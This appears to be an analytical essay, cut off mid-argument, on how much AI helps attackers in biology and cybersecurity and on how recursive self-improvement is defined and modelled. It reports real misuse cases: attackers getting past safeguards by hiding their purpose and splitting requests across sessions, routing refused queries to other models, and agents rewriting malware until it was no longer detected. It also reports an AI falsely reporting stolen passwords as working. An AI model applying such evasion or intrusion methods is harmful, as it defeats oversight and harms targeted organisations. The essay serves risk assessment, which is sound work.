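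Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made them look worse than they were. The study had other weaknesses too. Participants knew which condition they were in, some had experience in testing language models, and a few found benchmark questions posted online. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

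The laboratory and computer trials both took place around mid-2025 and used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. So better models can't explain why the uplift was about 4 at the computer and perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory.

Part of the explanation is that whoever writes a test question has already done much of the work a user would have to do. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an article by one of the people behind the laboratory trial. But experts wrote those questions. Someone who already knows what went wrong can describe it precisely and recognise a bad answer, while a novice with a failed experiment may not know which detail matters. Even with the right answer, a novice still has to carry it out, often many times in a row.

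Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Lack of practical skill doesn't fully explain the gap between what AI can do on paper and how much it helps in the lab. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the comparison group managed it without AI, and it was the task in which AI helped most clearly. AI helped least with a task that depended heavily on analysing DNA sequences. The models often got the sequences wrong and recommended the wrong materials, and slightly fewer people completed the task with AI than without it. These were errors in reasoning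 about biology, which later models may well have fixed. Hong and colleagues mention a newer specialised system that makes fewer of them. If such errors were the main obstacle, the gap could close faster than it would if the only obstacle were a lack of practical skill.

Attackers might also get more help from the same models by using them better. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. Practice may not be enough to fix this, since the people who used AI most in the laboratory trial were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

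### What developers report about biology

It may be better to study experts than novices. A trained biologist can already do the steps at which novices fail, so even modest help could take them much further. Trials with novices help estimate how many people could attempt an attack, but researchers would learn more about how bad the worst attack could be by studying experts.

Anthropic has run trials with novices before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues report that its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. The Claude 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants, too few to give a precise figure.

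Anthropic's position on how much its models could help skilled users changed in 2026. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse the company had stopped, tests had clearly put Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot make that same assurance" for its current models. This means that tests no longer rule out such help, which is a weaker claim than a finding that current models provide it. Because of that uncertainty, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broader restrictions on biology.

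The September report also describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have served either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, so none is clearly misuse. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifiers limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.

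The most worrying case for anyone relying on refusals involved a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer set it up to use another company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

These cases are better evidence that researchers want AI's help than that it makes them more capable. Trained researchers with access to laboratories disguised their locations and identities to use the strongest models. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a lot of work, but nobody has measured whether the models improved the experiments. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

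### What attackers have done with AI

Misuse is much better documented in cybersecurity. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and Claude did most of the rest. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so someone had to check its results.

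The certification company AI CERTs reported that AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but noted that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. If every step took equal effort and human labour were the only limit, people doing 10% of the work could run ten times as many attacks. The real multiplier was probably lower, because the steps left to people may have been the hard ones and checking the AI's false claims takes time.

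By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. The cases in its report of that month run from December 2025 to August 2026, and they include attackers with very different resources:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until they no longer did. In one intrusion the group took more than 300,000 national identity records.
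- People whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another theft, which lasted about 34 hours, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, meaning flaws that the maker of a product does not yet know about, in a single month.
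- A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using stolen access to AI models. With Claude's help the activist developed a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw, and got into at least four websites with it. In another intrusion the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It judges how much AI helped by the speed, scale and depth of the attacks, but has no comparison group. Its conclusion is most convincing for the activist, who did alone what would normally take a team. It is harder to assess for a state intelligence service or ShinyHunters, since both kinds of attacker were stealing data on a large scale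 before they had AI agents.

Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. It analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 67.3% of them, people had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. Anthropic found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised AI agents to work together, and no longer in technical skill. Even this sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, and it leaves out anyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

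The harm in these cases was theft, extortion and spying, far less than what Bostrom would call devastation. Some intrusions came close to affecting physical equipment. The criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

The clearest real example of the premise about labour comes from weapons work. The September report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, doing research or reviewing the code. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across separate sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude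 what had gone wrong. The case shows a group using AI to fill a gap in its staff, but it does not show that AI can turn an amateur into a missile engineer, because these people already had hardware and expertise.

### What models can do in tests

None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest models, so tests give a better idea of what those models could do for an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has published the most detailed series of test results.

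One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert that long. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

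h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon 5.9 times as long. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

The estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test was too easy to show the limits of its ability. AISI also limited how much text each model could process on a task, which made the models look weaker than they were. The direction of change doesn't depend on these details. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over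 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and an average of 50% by the time of the report.

Most of the tasks in the time-horizon suite test a single skill. To find out whether a model can string many steps together, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break through. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records. The results since then have improved quickly:

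| Range | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
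| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy's builders left no weak path for the model to find, which avoids a fair objection to the earlier ranges. The range follows many of the recommended defensive practices and took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

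GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. It may not always succeed, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000, which many criminals could afford. However, AISI tested a pre-release version in November with its cyber safeguards switched off, and a customer would have to get past those safeguards.

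It is less certain how these results carry over to real targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, concludes that using the model for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can get in but can't stay hidden is much less dangerous to an organisation whose staff watch the network.

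OpenAI's safety policy has the same difficulty with the word "hardened". A model reaches its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without detailed human direction, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. OpenAI at first wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. Irregular's finding about GPT-6 Astra need not contradict this, since a network can follow many good practices and still be easier to enter than the best-defended ones. Most school and hospital networks are probably closer to the first kind.

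Some evidence also comes from outside the test ranges. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked a live company with real staff and defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

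Attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to wait for an open-weight one. AISI found in its 2025 tests that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it later measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that those measurements may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### What the lack of a disaster shows

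Trials go out of date quickly, especially when they find that AI did not help. The participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, nearly a year and a half older than those of December 2026. If a model helped people then, its successors can probably help them at least as much when their safeguards are off, so a positive result keeps much of its value as a lower limit. A null result gives little reassurance about later models, and it becomes less informative with each new generation.

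Trials cannot measure how often people attempt catastrophic attacks, and there are so few past cases that one more success or failure would change any estimate a great deal. Among the best-documented cases is Aum Shinrikyo's failure to produce biological weapons, which happened three decades ago without AI.

The absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Three years without such an attack would have a probability of about 94% if the yearly chance were 2%, and about 73% if it were 10%. Someone who began by considering those two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 56%, up from 50%. Even that small shift assumes that the danger stayed constant, whereas the models capable of the most serious help have existed for months rather than years.

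The absence of disasters doesn't support the alarming view either. Safeguards may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have tried, and a count of disasters can't distinguish between the two. Records of failed and abandoned attempts would be far more informative, but they are mostly in police files and the private logs of AI companies. Anthropic believes that no private company had published evidence of possible use of its platform to develop biological weapons before Anthropic's own report of September 2026.

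## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Trials that measure how much AI helps attackers would go out of date even faster if AI systems took over much of the work of building their successors. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is, roughly, a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next system. An intelligence explosion is RSI that makes AI capabilities grow at an accelerating rate.

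People use these terms so differently that they can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun. In its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic wrote of RSI, "We are not there yet." OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Both may be right, because Anthropic meant a system that develops its own successor with no human help, and early signs of that could appear long before anyone builds such a system.

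### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

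Some quotations of Good leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Technological Singularity*, by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, includes it. The condition concerns loss of control, not misuse.

Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. A system that far surpassed every AI researcher but not every novelist would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could start the process. The argument also leaves open the possibility that each machine would be only slightly better than the last while the next improvement became harder to find. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing intelligent systems by a proportionate amount. If it is false, Good's claim that an intelligence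 explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compares the wording of 28 publications, starting with Good's. Most of their terms were never adopted by anyone else, but "recursive self-improvement", which comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was. In 2007 Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In his account, truly recursive self-improvement would appear only once the system had general intelligence and a good grasp of how parts and wholes fit together. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) interprets Yudkowsky as requiring growth in the system's capacity to improve, beyond better performance at its tasks. For example, a chess program that practises until it beats everyone may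 be no better at learning than when it started.

Also in 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a self-improving AI as a system that "understands its own behavior" and can "make changes to itself in order to improve itself". This description doesn't require that one improvement make the next easier. Omohundro also claimed that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. That claim matters mainly for loss of control, because a company or a government can direct an AI system to build a better one whether or not the system wants to improve itself.

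In the simplest version, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an "early version of the AI could design an improved version of itself", the improved version could do the same, and the process "might continue long enough" to cause an intelligence explosion. Good treated the explosion as certain once the right machine existed, but Bostrom allows for self-improvement that begins and then stalls.

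In all four accounts, the machine does the designing. Most people now argue about a somewhat different situation, in which a company's staff use one model to help build the next.

### What gets better

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted most of them by what the system improves:

- 393 papers concern improvement during use. The system revises its answers, adjusts its weights to the task at hand, or changes its harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, such as its instructions, tools and memory.
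- 340 concern training, where a model produces examples or scores that developers then use to train it further.
- 318 concern evaluation, where the thing that improves is the judge of what counts as better.
- 139 concern research, where the system proposes ideas, runs experiments or discovers algorithms.

The other 60 are about theory, limits and safety.

Chen and colleagues separate "bounded self-refinement" from "open-ended" RSI. A bounded system improves against a fixed, external measure of quality. An open-ended system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and no fixed external measure remains. Nearly all the papers describe bounded systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this tells us little about the leading AI companies, because outsiders see only what those companies publish.

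Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a less demanding test for recursion. They describe any single improvement in this way:

new version = improver(old version, feedback)

The improver is whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and the feedback is information about how well the old version worked. Usually the model or its harness gets better while the improver stays the same. The improvement is recursive if the improver gets better too.

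Suppose a program rewrites part of its own code every night and keeps any change that raises its score on a fixed test. If its score is much higher after a month, but it still finds only about one useful change in every hundred it tries, the improvement is ordinary. If it had also learned to find one in every ten, Liu and colleagues could call the process recursive. Chen and colleagues would still call it bounded, because the test never changed.

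In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a scale that makes much the same distinction as Liu and colleagues. Its lowest level is self-modification, which need not improve anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code. "Weak" RSI improves performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, while "strong" RSI improves the ability to improve. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues classified virtually all self-improving language models as weak and judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level.

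### How much people still do

A person may review every change that an AI system proposes, or an automatic test may choose the changes while people audit the results and decide what to release. Chen and colleagues call it a closed loop when the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished two versions of RSI in June 2026. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor". The "prosaic" version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", in which people may still do much of the work. Anthropic's essay, which Clark co-wrote, uses "RSI" only for the maximalist version.

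Maximalist and prosaic RSI could each happen without the other, so they differ in more than degree, despite their names. An AI system might design its successor alone but take ten years, while people with AI assistants could do the same job in one. In that case, the system's autonomy would not bring better AI any sooner. Conversely, a laboratory's progress could keep speeding up even though its AI systems still depended on human direction.

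Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, offers a more exact way to describe the division of labour. Cotra's milestones, which apply to any sector of the economy, depend on what would happen if either the people or the AI systems disappeared. Here they are for an imaginary laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year with both:

| Milestone | What it means | Example |
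|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI systems can just barely keep going without people | Without people, progress falls to 2 |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing all the people | Without people, progress falls to 50; without AI, it falls to 40 |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up if the people left | Without people, progress rises to 105 |

Clark's maximalist version could arrive at about the point of adequacy, when AI systems might still be much slower alone than with human colleagues. The prosaic version could begin before that. "Full automation" is therefore a poor guide to speed, because it may describe a system that works slowly without human help or one that people would only slow down.

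In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any case from one where people still do almost all the work to one where AI does all of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it similarly loosely on his weblog, as "when AI systems help train their successors". Under such definitions RSI has already begun, and the useful questions are how much AI contributes and how fast that share is growing.

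### Changing itself or building a successor

Taken literally, "self-improvement" means that a system changes itself but remains in some sense the same system. AI companies mostly train new models to replace old ones instead. An online discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls the first "hard" RSI and the second "easy" RSI. If GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch, that would be easy RSI. If GPT-5 turned itself into a system with a different design without losing any of the information in its weights, that would be hard RSI. The post suggests that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

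The author also argues that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment (an AI system having goals its makers did not intend), because the system keeps its goals. This seems wrong if the goals were bad to begin with. But the distinction does identify a problem for an AI system that builds a successor, since the successor might not share its goals. A human criminal who wanted a more capable assistant would have a similar problem with either kind of RSI, and would probably not care which kind produced it.

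Ord counts both as RSI. Bostrom's wording, "an improved version of itself", could be stretched to cover a new model. Omohundro's definition, in which the system makes changes to itself, fits a new model less easily.

### Whether the gains must compound

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to produce each new model. If it adopts an AI coding assistant and then takes 8 months for every model, the gain is large but happens only once. If each new model is instead a better assistant than the last, the gains compound, and the time might fall to 8 months, then 5, then 3.

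Clark's prosaic version requires compounding, as does any definition of an intelligence explosion. Ord's usage doesn't require it, so it also includes cases in which AI speeds up progress by a fixed multiple, or in which the gains "quickly fizzle out". This makes it easier to ask whether RSI would accelerate, because acceleration isn't part of the definition. But a forecast of "recursive self-improvement by 2027" could then describe anything from slightly faster programming to a transformed world.

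Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) describe a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software alone, without more or better computer chips. Some economists define the end result by its effect on the whole economy. William Nordhaus (2021) uses "Singularity" for economic growth above 20% a year, and Davidson (2021) uses "explosive growth" for growth above 30%. These economic definitions are of little use for judging the danger from misuse, because an AI system could become much better at breaking into computers long before economic growth reached either threshold.

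### How Anthropic and OpenAI turn the idea into thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one called "Automated R&D (research and development) in key domains". It covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because faster progress there could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

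The current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. A model meets the threshold in either of two ways:

- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate means both the rate it would expect, and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

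Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Anthropic's example is a normal year that brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

A laboratory could double its researchers' productivity and still fall far short of this, for instance if it had no spare computers to run the extra experiments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April which kind of doubling it meant, after readers of an earlier version were unsure.

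The July revision covers a case in which good ideas are running out and the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI doubles it, bringing it back to the old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress would most likely continue at the same pace as before. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

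The words "or expect" mattered on 10 November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on expected progress rather than anything it had observed in current models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July.

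OpenAI sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical, in the version of its *Preparedness Framework* announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, its effect is like giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing such a model. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development.

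OpenAI uses the term "recursively self-improving" for its Critical level and equates it with fully automated AI research. The level is reached when either an agent works as a "superhuman research-scientist", or an improvement of a whole model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

If AI tripled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's speed test also does not quite match its own description of the threshold as fully automated research, because people might still choose every experiment in a laboratory that worked five times as fast as in 2024.

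*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI never explains "superhuman research-scientist", although AI already outperforms people in some narrow areas. It also objects that OpenAI assesses its own work. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI's wording may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was coming. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

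### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases: a model that revises its own answer, an agent that rewrites its own tools, an AI system that writes most of a laboratory's code while people decide what to research, and an AI system that designs and trains its successor by itself. Some entries are debatable because most definitions predate at least one of the cases.

| Definition | Revises its answer | Rewrites its tools | Writes a laboratory's code | Builds a successor alone |
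|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's explosion | No | No | No | If it far surpasses people at everything |
| Yudkowsky | No | If it gets better at improving itself | No | If the successor counts as itself |
| Omohundro | No | If it understands its own behaviour | No | If the successor counts as itself |
| Bostrom | No | If the new version can repeat the step | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No | If the tools help it to improve | If each model is more help with the next | If the successor is a better designer |
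| Chen and colleagues, open-ended | No | Not while a fixed test judges it | No | If it also sets the standards |
| Ord | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clark, prosaic | No | If it gives laboratories a compounding speed-up | If the speed-up compounds | If the speed-up compounds |
| Clark, maximalist | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's threshold | No | No | If progress doubles and looks set to accelerate | If it can replace the research staff at a competitive cost |
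| OpenAI's Critical threshold | No | No | If a generation takes a fifth of the 2024 time | If it is superhuman, or that fast |

No definition of recursive self-improvement covers a model that only criticises and rewrites its own answer. Its weights and tools stay the same, so it starts the next task no more capable than before. The answer itself may improve only a little. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation by nine language models, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness less. They also cite work showing that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The case is different if developers train the model on its best revisions, because the improvement then lasts.

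Cases where an agent rewrites its own tools are harder to classify. Writing itself a better program for finding faults in its own code makes an agent better at improving itself, while a better web search program improves its searches but doesn't help it write the next program. Research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code that runs them. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Practical systems instead try a change and see whether it raises their score on a test that people designed, which is why Chen and colleagues would call them bounded.

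The laboratory case is close to current practice. By May 2026 Claude was reportedly writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, while people still decided which research problems mattered. Cotra's test shows why this doesn't mean that AI was doing 80% of the work. If the staff left and nothing else could choose sensible experiments, progress might stop altogether, whereas if the AI systems vanished, the staff could still write the code themselves, more slowly. Whether this laboratory is engaged in RSI depends almost entirely on the definition. Ord would say that it is, Clark's maximalist would say that it isn't, and the two companies' answer would depend on measurements of speed.

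The AI system that builds its successor alone comes closest to what Good and Bostrom had in mind, but the definitions disagree even about this case. If the system needed ten years and a vast budget to produce a slightly better model, it would meet the maximalist definition but fail Anthropic's test of cost. It would also be less useful to someone hoping to misuse the results than the laboratory full of people, if the laboratory could produce a much stronger model within a year.

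## Would self-improvement accelerate or run out?

Better AI systems can do more research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Whether recursive self-improvement accelerates depends on which of these effects is stronger, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell. The mathematics counts against some of the more extreme predictions, such as capability becoming infinite by a certain date, but it also shows that AI could improve extremely fast without its capability becoming infinite.

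### Chalmers's argument

Good asserted that an intelligence explosion would follow once a machine could design better machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke that claim into steps that critics could dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

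1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is more modest than it sounds. Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

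Chalmers defends the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably build AI with a method they can keep improving. Human reproduction is not such a method, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. But developers who reach human level by machine learning could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a chain of machines, each of which builds one significantly more intelligent than itself. For this step, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. If every machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the chain. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chain could continue forever without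 producing a machine more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this sort perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And if Turing could design a computer when most people could not, his design ability was probably far above average.

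Thorstad seems right about the example. It shows that returns can be high at one moment, but the argument requires them to stay high through many generations. For Chalmers's purposes, however, the thesis has to hold only for some type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to far surpass people.

Chalmers also restates the argument without "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it is a single thing. Suppose some ability, such as programming, makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. Unless something prevented it, programming ability would then explode, and other abilities would explode too to the extent that they are correlated with it. Chalmers lists creating weapons among the abilities people care about, along with doing science and being happy. How closely each is correlated with programming ability is an open question, so an explosion in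 the ability to design AI would not necessarily bring an explosion in the ability to do harm.

### The standard growth model

Economists replace "proportionate" with a number. Most recent models of self-improvement use some version of this equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A measures the AI system's capability, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much an increase in capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. The table assumes the first doubling of capability takes one year.

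| r | Growth | Each doubling takes | First five doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 1.41 times as long as the last | 11.2 years |
| 1 | Exponential | As long as the last | 5 years |
| 1.5 | Explosive | 0.71 times as long as the last | 2.8 years |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If r were 1.5, they would all finish in about 3.4 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The claim is that the curve might fit reality well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before something interrupts the growth.

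The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, A is technology or ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes how much progress comes from having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 1.52 times as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Because A has an exponent below 1, progress is slower than exponential when the number of researchers is fixed. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population had grown.

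AI changes the model because software can supply the researchers. Let C be the amount of computing power devoted to research, and let A now be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research labour it gets out of each unit of computing power. The amount of labour is then

L = C × A

and putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive if λ is greater than β, that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of the research.

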